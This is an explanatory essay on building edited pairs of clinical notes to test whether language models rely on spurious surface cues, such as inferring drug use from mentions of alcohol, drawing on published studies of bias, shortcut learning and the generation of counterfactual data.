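# Using edited clinical notes to test whether language models rely on surface cues

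## What a surface cue is and how an edited note exposes it

Clinical notes are the free-text part of a medical record. Doctors and nurses write them to tell one another what has happened to a patient and what should happen next. One hospital stay can produce a triage note in the emergency department, a report on every scan, and a discharge summary, which is a long narrative covering why the patient was admitted, what happened during the stay, and the instructions for after discharge.

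Researchers give these notes to language models for several kinds of task. In extraction, the model picks out a fact that the note already contains, such as whether the patient smokes. Classification is similar. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, used a benchmark in which a model marks each of sixteen diseases as present or absent in a discharge summary. Other tasks require the model to infer something the note doesn't state, such as an outcome (whether the patient will need a hospital bed), a diagnosis, or a triage level. Most triage scales have five grades of urgency, according to *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language processing in emergency departments. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, illustrates the range of tasks, with 87 tasks from 59 datasets in nine languages.

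Two sources of text come up often. MIMIC is a family of research databases of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its notes collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), contains 331,794 discharge summaries without names or other identifying details. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, including 12,723 in English. Many of the questions open with a paragraph describing a patient.

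A model can get such a task right for a reason that has nothing to do with the patient's condition. Take an invented social history, the part of a note that covers how a patient lives:

> Lives with his brother. Drinks two or three beers every night. Denies drug use.

The task is to label the patient's drug use as "current", "past" or "none". The correct label is "none" because of the note's last sentence. That sentence is the *intended content*, the information in a text that should determine the answer. In a hospital where heavy drinkers use drugs more often than other patients do, the mention of nightly beer predicts the label "current", but it has no bearing on whether that label is correct for this man. Such a feature is called a *surface cue*, spurious feature or shortcut. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that real models do wrongly infer drug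 use from mentions of alcohol and smoking.

### Why accuracy on held-out notes does not settle the matter

The usual way to test a model is to split a dataset at random, train on the larger part and measure accuracy on the held-out part. Jin and colleagues split MedQA this way, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. A model can't score well on held-out questions by memory alone, but it can still do so by relying on surface cues, because a random split leaves those cues about equally common in both parts.

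A model can score well on held-out notes without using what they say about drugs. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 notes from one hospital, the patient either drinks nightly and currently uses drugs or does neither. A rule that answers "current" for every nightly drinker and "none" for everyone else would score 95% on the training notes and about 95% on the held-out ones, even though it ignores the drug statement. A rule that uses only the drug statement might score 97%, since some notes are ambiguous and annotators make mistakes. Those two scores alone would not reveal that the first rule relies on drinking. At a second hospital, where drinking and drug use go together in only 70 of every 100 notes, the first rule's score would drop to 70%, while the second's would stay about the same.

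If the two features always occur together in the sample, both rules give the same answer for every note, and no number of held-out notes from that source will show which rule a model uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and it predicted pneumonia reasonably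 well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Testing at another hospital can reveal that a model relies on a surface cue, as it did with the X-ray classifier. But accuracy can fall at a new site for many reasons, such as different patients or different abbreviations, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which one is responsible. The cue may also predict the correct answer at the second site, in which case relying on it won't lower accuracy.

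A clinical experiment shows that even near-identical models can differ in ways the ordinary score does not reveal. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifteen versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, varying only the type of recurrent unit and the random seed (which fixes the random choices made in training). The data were lab values, medications and codes from the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients, with no free text. On held-out data the fifteen models scored nearly the same, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a normalised precision-recall measure.

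The team then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records, and in a further experiment they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. They reasoned that the timing and selection of tests depend heavily on ward routine, so a model that tracked the patient's physiology should not react much. Scores fell and differed more between models. Of two models that differed only in their random seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other, and most of the flipped decisions occurred for different patients at different times in the two models.

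D'Amour and colleagues concede that the time of a test carries some physiological information, so it is not purely a surface cue. But in a preliminary run, a model trained without the time stamps matched the original on ordinary held-out data, so nothing in the training data required a model to rely on them. Some models relied on them more than others, largely by chance, and only tests with altered inputs revealed which ones.

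### What makes a feature spurious

Correlation alone cannot distinguish intended content from a surface cue, because the denial and the beer both have some predictive value during training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, use causation instead. They call a feature spuriously correlated with a label if intervening on the feature would not change whether the label applies, or vice versa. In the invented note, deleting the beer leaves "none" correct because the man still denies drug use, while replacing the denial with a report of cocaine use makes "none" wrong.

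If the beer does not make the label true, something else has to explain why the two occur together. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two mechanisms. One is confounding, where an unobserved common cause influences both. For example, a stressful stretch of unemployment might lead some patients to both drink and use drugs. The other is selection, where whether a case enters the dataset depends on both features. MIMIC-IV, for example, covers patients who came through an emergency department or an intensive care unit (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). If a unit admitted people because of drink or because of drugs, and hardly anyone else, its patients who do not drink would be very likely to use drugs, even if the two habits were unrelated in the wider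 population. Selection can thus produce a cue that points in the opposite direction from the one a clinician would guess.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on the task, and Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst. The nightly beer is a surface cue when the task is to identify the patient's drug-use status, but intended content when the task is to identify whether he drinks. The example works because the task is to report the status that the note documents, which the denial settles. The classification is less clear when the task is prediction. A doctor who wonders whether this patient uses drugs despite the denial could reasonably give the drinking some weight, and a model that forecasts liver disease certainly should. An edit also changes the note without changing the patient. This hardly matters in extraction, where the correct answer depends on the text, but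 it matters in outcome prediction, because deleting a sentence may change the best forecast from the remaining text but cannot change what later happened to the patient.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues turn the requirement that a cue should make no difference into a formula. Let f be the model, X the note, and Z the information that should not influence the answer, here what the note records about drinking. Write X(z) for the note as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

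f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z.

In the example, the values of Z include nightly beer, wine at weekends, a statement that the patient never drinks, and no mention of alcohol. The equality has to hold between any two of these values, and it has to hold for every note (strictly, with exceptions of probability zero), not just on average. If a model wrongly switched ten patients from "none" to "current" and ten others from "current" to "none", its average would stay the same, but it would fail the condition for all twenty patients.

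We never observe X(z′), because the hospital has only one note for this man, the one that mentions beer. Veitch and colleagues therefore consider the condition impossible to check from observed data alone, and they derive statistical patterns that an invariant model must show. However, a model can show these patterns and still react to the cue.

The more direct approach is to write the missing note. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) explain in *CausaLM* that when two concepts in a text are strongly correlated, a method that considers only correlations cannot show whether the first, the second or both drive a prediction. Comparing the model's output on the text with its output on a version where one concept is different can show this. Because they thought such versions could not be produced automatically in most cases, they built their own method around the model's internal representations.

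A *counterfactual edit* changes one chosen factor in a text and leaves everything else as it was. The original and its edited copy form an *edited pair*. Kaushik and colleagues collected thousands of edited texts, including film reviews, and combined them with the originals into a counterfactually augmented dataset. In the notation above, a pair consists of one X(z) and one X(z′), and running the model on both tests a single instance of the equality. Different answers prove that the model is not invariant, but equal answers don't prove that it is, because its answer might still change with wine in place of beer, or in another patient's note. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) likewise notes that tests built from small expert edits can reveal that a model is wrong near a given example but cannot confirm that it is right.

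### Why one kind of edit is not enough

An *answer-preserving edit* is one after which the correct answer is the same. Removing the beer is such an edit:

> Lives with his brother. Denies drug use.

The correct status is still "none", so any change in the model's answer exposes reliance on the cue. An *answer-changing edit* is one after which the correct answer is different. Here the beer stays and the denial gives way to current use:

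> Lives with his brother. Drinks two or three beers every night. Uses cocaine most weekends.

Now the correct status is "current", and a model that responds to the intended content has to change its answer. Each of the two edits can change the model's answer or leave it the same, so there are four possible results. The third column gives an example set of answers for each result, for the original note, the note with the beer removed, and the note with the denial replaced, in that order.

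| Beer removed (answer should stay) | Denial replaced (answer should change) | Example answers | A rule that would produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Changes | none, none, current | Follow the drug statement |
| Stays | Stays | none, none, none | Answer "none" to every note |
| Changes | Changes | past, none, current | Follow the drug statement, but answer "past" when a denial appears beside heavy drinking |
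| Changes | Stays | current, none, current | Answer "current" whenever the note mentions drinking |

The rule in the second row passes the first test and fails the second. Because it always gives the same answer, it is counterfactually invariant to the beer and to every other cue. It is also 90% accurate if 90 of every 100 patients in a dataset do not use drugs. It would get a perfect score on a test set made up only of answer-preserving edits. Veitch and colleagues avoid this problem in training by looking for the most accurate model among the invariant ones. In testing, answer-changing edits are needed to expose such a rule.

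Answer-changing edits can also miss reliance on a surface cue, as the third row shows. The model changes its answer from "past" to "current" when cocaine is added, so it does respond to the drug statement and would pass a test that contained only edits of this kind. Yet when the note denies drug use but mentions two or three beers, the model answers that the patient used drugs in the past.

A model can also change its answer and still be wrong. The sequence "current, current, none" has the same pattern as the first row, but all three answers are wrong. The tester therefore needs to compare each answer with the expected one as well as with the answer to the paired note. Gardner and colleagues do this with a score that credits a model only if it is right on every member of a set of related edits.

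The last row is ambiguous in a way that the table conceals. Its answers fit a model that responds to nothing but the drinking. They also fit a model that takes in both sentences and gives the beer so much weight that it overrides the denial. These are different faults, and a fourth version of the note can tell them apart:

> Lives with his brother. Uses cocaine most weekends.

With no drink to react to, the first model answers "none" and misses a plain statement of drug use. The second answers "current".

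## Choosing a cue to test and stating the expected answer

The cue and the correct answers were known for the invented note about the beer drinker, but a tester who starts from real notes has to choose a cue and decide the correct answer for each edited note. Any of thousands of features might be a cue, and editing notes takes too long to try them all. Deciding the correct answer is sometimes harder than writing the edit.

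### Where candidate cues come from

Clinicians can suggest some cues to test from experience, because they know which assumptions their colleagues make about patients. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) introduced EquityMedQA, a collection of medical questions meant to draw out biased answers. Its writers worked partly from known misconceptions about race and partly from 121 answers by Google's Med-PaLM 2 that at least one of three physicians had marked as biased. This approach finds only cues that somebody already suspects or happens to notice.

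A second method is to compare error rates. The tester takes notes that share the same correct answer, sorts them by whether the candidate cue is present, and checks whether the model errs more often in one group. Sakib and colleagues (2025) did this for drug status, using social-history sections from MIMIC in which annotators had marked each patient's use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. Among notes whose correct drug status was "none" or unknown, they measured the false positive rate, the share that a model labelled as current or past drug use. Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B, tested zero-shot (with instructions but no worked examples), wrongly reported drug use in 66.21% of the alcohol-positive notes (those that document current or past drinking) and 28.83% of the alcohol-negative ones. The rates were 61.11% for smoking-positive notes and 29.76% for smoking-negative ones.

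There is a formal reason to compare only notes with the same correct answer. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the true label Y shapes the text, as a disease shapes what a doctor writes, then a model that is counterfactually invariant to a cue Z must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

Among cases with the same true label, the model's answers must be statistically independent of the cue. Rates of 66% and 29% clearly break that condition. But the proof assumes that nothing outside the analysis influences both the cue and the text, which is probably false here. The published percentages fit 145 alcohol-positive and 222 alcohol-negative notes. About 59% of the alcohol-positive notes also document smoking, compared with 34% of the alcohol-negative notes. A model that ignored alcohol and responded to smoking would therefore also make more errors on the alcohol-positive notes. The comparison makes alcohol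 a good candidate, but an edit is needed to test whether alcohol is responsible.

### What deleting the alcohol mentions showed

Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of alcohol, and the false positive rate on alcohol-positive notes fell from 66.21% to 55.17%, or from 96 wrong notes to 80. This removed about 11 percentage points of the original 37-point gap between the two groups, a little under a third. The researchers conclude that alcohol mentions cause some of the errors, which is reasonable, but most of the gap is still unexplained.

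Part of the remainder may come from incomplete deletion. The dataset's annotation scheme marks only the word "alcohol" as the "trigger" in "Patient occasionally uses alcohol". Deleting only that word would leave "Patient occasionally uses", which reads more like drug use than the original. Smoking may account for another part, since the team deleted alcohol and smoking separately, never together. The drinkers' notes may also differ in ways unrelated to substances in general, such as having vaguer drug histories or more often not mentioning drugs at all.

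It is also unclear how much of the 11-point drop is due to removing the alcohol information. Any deletion shortens a note and may break its grammar, and that alone can change a model's answer. The study lacks a matched-deletion control, which would remove about as many words on an unrelated subject, such as the patient's job, from the same notes. The closest comparison is the deletion of smoking mentions from the alcohol-positive notes, which lowered the error rate only from 66.21% to 64.14%. That suggests the alcohol deletion had a specific effect, although smoking is itself a suspected cue and some of those notes may not mention it. But deletion can also move the error rate by several points in either direction in notes that record no drinking. Deleting alcohol mentions from alcohol-negative notes, where they would mostly be denials, lowered the zero-shot rate from 28.83% to 25.23%. When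 the prompt included three worked examples, the same deletion raised the rate from 11.71% to 16.22%.

Sakib and colleagues also report a gender gap. In alcohol-positive notes, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported drug use for 71.15% of men and 53.66% of women. These percentages are consistent with groups of 104 men and 41 women, which gives a 95% interval of roughly zero to 35 points for the 17-point gap. In alcohol-negative notes, the rates were nearly equal (28.42% for men, 29.13% for women). Qwen-72B made the error more often for women who drank (68.29%) than for men who drank (60.58%). Sakib and colleagues infer that models use gender as a signal, but they compared different patients and did not change the gender in any note, so the men's notes might describe heavier drinking. Their figures for patients who both smoke and drink are best left aside because 81.82% for women and 84.62% for men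 cannot average to the 73.26% they give for the whole group.

They then tried to reduce the errors with different prompts and fine-tuning (further training on labelled notes from the same source). The table gives false positive rates in per cent, and the last column gives the difference in percentage points.

| Model and set-up | Alcohol-positive | Alcohol-negative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, zero-shot | 66.21 | 28.83 | 37.4 |
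| With three examples | 48.28 | 11.71 | 36.6 |
| With up to eight examples | 45.52 | 10.81 | 34.7 |
| With a warning not to infer one habit from another | 40.69 | 5.41 | 35.3 |
| With examples and step-by-step reasoning | 33.79 | 6.76 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 73.10 | 37.39 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning | 32.41 | 12.16 | 20.3 |

The paper describes the three examples as a significant improvement, and they did lower the error rates, but they hardly changed the gap. They seem to have made the model less likely to report drug use in anyone, without making it treat drinkers and non-drinkers more alike. Step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning did narrow the gap. The reasoning prompt already contained the examples, so reasoning itself accounts for the drop from 48.28% to 33.79%, not the drop from 66.21% that the paper cites. The paper also reports only false positives,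 so a model that answered "none" to every note would score perfectly.

### Automated search

A computer can propose cues that nobody has thought of. But a search through hundreds of features will find some that match the labels by luck, and others that do match them in the data but that the model doesn't use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built a pipeline that deals with both problems. Their main trial used natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

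The pipeline first shows GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns. GPT-4o has to write each pattern, such as "the second sentence contains *never*, *no* or *not*", as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. This produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

Next comes a test of whether each pattern goes with any of the three labels more often than chance would allow. That makes 516 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would come out positive even if no pattern had any connection to any label. The pipeline therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which

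p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / 516) × 0.05.

The pipeline keeps the first k results, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among them to about 5%. The surviving patterns must then show the same association in the 30% of examples that the first round did not use. The pipeline merges patterns that tend to occur together, scores the rest and keeps the top ten.

The pipeline first uses the model under test in a check similar to the comparison of drinkers and non-drinkers. It takes examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one associated with it, and checks whether the model still gives the associated label unusually often. All ten patterns passed. The next step is causal verification. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. A pattern counts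 as verified if removing it lowers the tested model's probability for the associated label by at least three percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.

Ravuru and Srivastava verified nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, two older and smaller language models. They chose these models because earlier work had established which cues each relies on, and the pipeline found those cues again. For example, removing word overlap between the sentences lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 points. The pattern with the strongest association in the data, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, was not verified on either model. They take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in a dataset. The general point is right, but this case is weak evidence for it, because only 27 edited pairs were available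 and the average drop of 7.4 points was about as large as for some verified patterns.

Film reviews are a better example. The search picked out words like "excellent" and "awful", but all the words that could be tested were rejected in verification, five in one dataset and eight in another. When an edit removed such a word but kept the opinion, the model's answer barely changed.

A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The authors acknowledge that the method has limits. It finds only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss a caregiver's writing style. An edit may also change more than its target, so the measured effect is an upper bound. The authors did not try the method on clinical text.

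The pipeline has another limit. It can establish that a model uses a feature, but a person still has to decide whether the model should. In the results on online comments labelled as toxic or not, verification confirmed all ten patterns, and the largest effect came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Many people would say that such insults are exactly what makes a comment toxic.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched inside the model instead, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. They ran MIMIC discharge summaries through two of Google's Gemma 2 models and looked for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. It responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use,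 gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they artificially strengthened it, the share of patients the model classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. They had chosen the strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of mentioning race in a note. Still, the result suggests testing the same hospital course with and without the patient's race, followed by the same question.

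### Drawing a causal graph

Once there is a candidate cue, a small diagram helps show what the edit should and should not change. An arrow from one item to another means that changing the first would change the second.

```
shared causes → drinking → statements about alcohol → note
shared causes → drug use → statements about drugs   → note
```

To draw a causal graph, the tester writes down the condition that the answer is about, the suspected cue and the text, then adds anything that could link the cue to the condition. Here, a shared cause such as unemployment links drinking to drug use. One could also argue for an arrow from drinking to drug use, but it would make no difference to an extraction task. A graph for forecasting liver disease would need an arrow from drinking to the disease.

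The graph also shows where a clean edit is impossible. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into a part that the cue does not affect, a part that has no bearing on the label, and a part that the cue affects and that also bears on the label. "History of substance abuse" belongs to the third part because it could refer to alcohol, drugs or both. Deleting words from the phrase cannot remove the alcohol history and leave the drug history unchanged. A tester can exclude such notes or rewrite the phrase as two separate statements before editing. In the drug-status study, adding smoking to the graph, with its own arrow from the shared causes, would have shown in advance that deleting alcohol alone could not be expected to close the gap.

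### Fixing the expected answer before the model runs

The tester should use the graph to work out the expected answer for each text in a pair, and write both answers down before running the model. Suppose that 100 pairs differ only in the patient's sex and the model's answer changes in 20 of them. A tester who has not recorded the expected answers may look at those 20 and decide that the change was medically justified in 12, which leaves eight errors. Because the tester does not check whether the answer should have changed in any of the other 80 pairs, this review can only lower the error count.

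Preregistration guards against this. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) defines it as specifying what you will do and what you expect to find before you begin a study. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes a form in which researchers publicly post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis with a time stamp, and report any departures from the plan. Turk followed this procedure for a set of oncology edits.

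The expected answer can come from the way the cases are written. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 short cases across 44 specialties, using clinical guidelines to make sure that the first diagnostic steps would be the same for a man and a woman with identical findings. However, they asked the models to rank the five most likely diagnoses, and the same first steps don't quite guarantee the same ranking. Lupus, for example, is much more common in women, so a small difference in ranking isn't necessarily a mistake.

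Physicians can also supply the expected answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge each unedited case, for instance on whether the patient needed to be seen in person. The majority view became the correct answer for the original and for every rewrite, including those that changed the patient's gender or tone. To check that the rewrites had not changed the clinical meaning, the researchers also had physicians judge edited versions, never showing one physician two versions of the same case. They then repeated the analysis on the cases where the majority recommendation had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points on the rewrites, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, partly because the analysis excluded cases where their majority recommendation had changed.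 *Sense and Sensitivity* also acknowledges that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two texts are clinically equivalent.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a much weaker method, in which the model under test proposes both the edit and the new answer. In one case, the model doubled the weight of a patient about to receive heparin, a blood thinner, from 50 to 100 kg and raised the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. The new answer is correct because the dose is proportional to weight. In less clear cases, such a test mostly measures whether the model gives consistent answers.

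### When age and sex are evidence

Adjusting a dose for a patient's weight is not considered bias. Age and sex are harder to classify because a model should use them in some cases but not others, and medical opinion about which cases can change.

Stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, shows how the expected answer can depend on which version of a clinical score is used. Doctors have long estimated this risk with a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which gives one point for age 65 to 74, two points for age 75 or over, one point for being female, and further points for conditions such as diabetes. A 70-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and none of those conditions scores 1, and changing "man" to "woman" raises the score to 2. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* recounts that in 2024 the European Society of Cardiology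 recommended a version without the point for sex. The woman also scores 1 under that version, so the same edit is answer-changing under the old score and answer-preserving under the new one. Changing the age from 70 to 76 adds a point under both.

The evidence for including sex in the stroke risk score has also changed. Teppo, Lip and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*, studied 144,879 Finnish patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The score that included sex sorted patients by risk better in 2007–2008, but the score without it was marginally better by 2017–2018. The later patients were a more selected group, since 68% left the follow-up when they started blood thinners, compared with 20% in the early years. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review, notes that the European change rests on expert consensus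 and argues that women still face a higher risk after adjustment for other factors. Because the question is still open, a tester who uses such a case should record which guideline the expected answer follows.

Studies that swap a patient's gender usually try to filter out cases where sex matters, but their filters vary widely. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage, excluded only 22 of 9,368 cases, such as pregnancy-related and testicular complaints. Gourabathina and colleagues searched for a list of gender-specific terms and kept only 59 of 100 cancer cases for their gender edits. With so few exclusions, *EQUITRIAGE* almost certainly kept some patients with lower abdominal pain. In a 25-year-old woman, that pain can mean an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency, so a model may be right to give her a more urgent triage level than a man with the same symptoms.

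Race raises the same problem, and the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Ahsan and Wallace note that high blood pressure in pregnancy is more common among Black patients, so a model that ignored race could lose useful information about risk. But when they ask whether one patient's record contains evidence of the condition, they want the model to rely on that record, not on how common the condition is in a group. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that language models predicted risk better when given demographic facts, but could not determine whether the gain came from real differences in risk or from stereotypes learned in training.

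Many fairness tests don't make such distinctions. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They recommend stating whether an expected answer rests on fact or on a value. Whether a stroke score includes a point for sex is a matter of fact, but people who agree on the statistics can still disagree about whether a hospital should let race affect its predictions of who will become violent, because that is a question of values.

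EquityMedQA includes pairs of questions whose answers should be the same and pairs whose answers should differ. The formula for kidney function should be the same whatever the patient's race, while a change of country can change the most likely diagnosis. Raters first judged whether the ideal answers to a pair should differ, then whether the model's answers did. They could see the model's answers throughout, so they did not fix the expected answer in advance. They also disagreed, with health equity experts saying more often than physicians that the ideal answers should differ. When clinicians can't agree on a pair, the tester can drop it or report it separately, but should not count the model's answer as an error.

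## Writing the edited notes

Once the tester has chosen a cue and written down the expected answers, someone or something has to produce the edited text. A person can revise the note, a program can swap words by rule or fill in a template, or a language model can rewrite the note. The differences show up even in a short example. Here is the beer drinker again, with the rest of an invented emergency note around his social history:

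> HPI: 54M, fell on stairs at home. Smells of EtOH.
> Social: Lives with his brother. Drinks two or three beers every night. Denies drug use.
> Plan: CT head. Thiamine. Monitor for withdrawal.

HPI stands for "history of present illness", 54M for a 54-year-old man and EtOH for alcohol. Thiamine is a vitamin that doctors often give to heavy drinkers. The task is still to label the patient's drug use, so the correct answer is "none". The edit should make him a non-drinker without changing the correct answer.

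### One note, four edits

A careful human editor might write this:

> HPI: 54M, fell on stairs at home.
> Social: Lives with his brother. Does not drink. Denies drug use.
> Plan: CT head.

The original note reflected the man's drinking in four places, and the editor changed all of them. If "Monitor for withdrawal" had stayed in a note about a man who does not drink, it would have suggested withdrawal from drugs and given a model some reason to doubt his denial of drug use.

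A rule could replace any sentence that contains "drinks", "beer", "wine" or "alcohol" with "Does not drink":

> HPI: 54M, fell on stairs at home. Smells of EtOH.
> Social: Lives with his brother. Does not drink. Denies drug use.
> Plan: CT head. Thiamine. Monitor for withdrawal.

The edited note now contradicts itself. Adding "EtOH" to the word list would fix the first line, but few people would think to include the name of a vitamin.

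With a template, the tester discards the original wording and builds both texts from slots:

> 54-year-old man with a fall. Alcohol use: none. Drug use: none.

The other text in the pair has "two or three beers every night" in the alcohol slot. The two texts can't differ anywhere else, but no clinician wrote either one, and the smell of alcohol and the plan are no longer in the note.

A language model asked to rewrite the note for a non-drinker might return this:

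> HPI: 54-year-old man who slipped on the stairs at home. No loss of consciousness.
> Social: Lives with his brother. Does not drink or smoke. Denies drug use.
> Plan: CT head.

The edited note reads well and no longer mentions drinking. But the model also spelled out an abbreviation, invented a negative finding and added a statement about smoking, which is itself a suspected cue for drug use.

| Method | Cost | What it can change | Typical fault |
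|---|---|---|---|
| Human revision | Minutes of paid time per text, and more money if the editors are clinicians | Anything a person can describe | Editors make different changes and overlook mentions |
| Rule-based substitution | Almost nothing once the rule exists | Words and numbers in a predictable form | Contradictions with the rest of the note |
| Template | Design work at the start | Only facts that have a slot | Text unlike a real note |
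| Rewriting by a language model | Seconds or minutes of computing, plus checking | Almost anything | Extra changes and invented facts |

### Film reviews with the opinion reversed

The standard instructions for human editors come from a dataset Kaushik and colleagues built in 2019. They took 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative, leaving out the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable. They gave each review to two people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They told these editors to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and change nothing unnecessary.

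Some editors swapped adjectives, changing a "captivating" thriller to a "mind numbing" one. Others added sarcastic quotation marks or changed a rating from 3 out of 10 stars to 8. A revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers spent four weeks inspecting the revisions and rejected about 2% because the opinion had not changed or the text was spam. They accepted no revision for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs.

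The researchers also built a second dataset, for natural language inference, in which editors rewrote one sentence of each pair and left the other unchanged. Three other workers then checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The whole study cost $10,778.14.

The instruction to change nothing unnecessary did not lead two editors to the same edit. If A is the set of positions that one editor changed in a review and B the set that the other changed, their agreement is

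|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the positions that both changed as a share of the positions that either changed. The average was 25.5%. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and only 16.2% for those of 301 to 329. Many discharge summaries are far longer than that, although "make him a non-drinker" does point to fewer places in a text than "make this review positive".

The researchers then trained classifiers on the original reviews, the revised ones or both. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of these classifiers. The Bi-LSTM is a small network that processes text in both directions and had no earlier training on language. BERT had already been trained on a large body of text.

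| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 81.7 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews scored 79.3% on new originals but 55.7% on revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. The words that editors left unchanged help explain the drop. "Horror" and "script" are more common in negative reviews, and "romantic" is more common in positive ones. Editors had no reason to change these words because they express no opinion, so in a revised review they are associated with the wrong label. When the training data contain both versions, each unchanged word appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either. The Bi-LSTM trained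 on both scored 81.7% on originals (81.5% in the paper's results table) and 92.0% on revised reviews. Training on twice as many original reviews instead gave 59.6% on revised ones, so the improvement did not come from the amount of data.

BERT lost only about five points on the revised reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest this is because its earlier training included text in which the misleading patterns did not hold. BERT lost far more on natural language inference. Even after training on 500,000 original sentence pairs, it scored 90.4% on original pairs and 54.3% on pairs whose first sentence an editor had rewritten.

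The revised reviews differed somewhat from ordinary reviews, however, and a BERT classifier trained to tell them from the originals was right 77.3% of the time. They also seem to have been easier to classify by sentiment, since a Bi-LSTM trained and tested on revised reviews scored 89.1%, compared with 79.3% for one trained and tested on originals. The words editors inserted most often include "great", "best" and "bad", so they may have stated opinions more bluntly than the original reviewers did. Similarly, a clinical editor who writes "uses cocaine daily" where real notes are more tentative could make an answer-changing test too easy.

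### Automatic generators

Hand editing is slow. *AutoCAD* (2022) also summarizes the criticism that editors' changes lack diversity, which can strengthen existing surface cues or introduce new ones. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an editor who has to reverse "It is great for kids" and will think of "not great" but may miss "great for no one".

Polyjuice is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user picks one of eight codes for the type of change, such as negation, deletion or a new quantity, and can leave blanks where the change should go. A filter removes results that are much less probable than the original sentence according to GPT-2. Crowd workers judged 76% to 86% of the results fluent, depending on the dataset.

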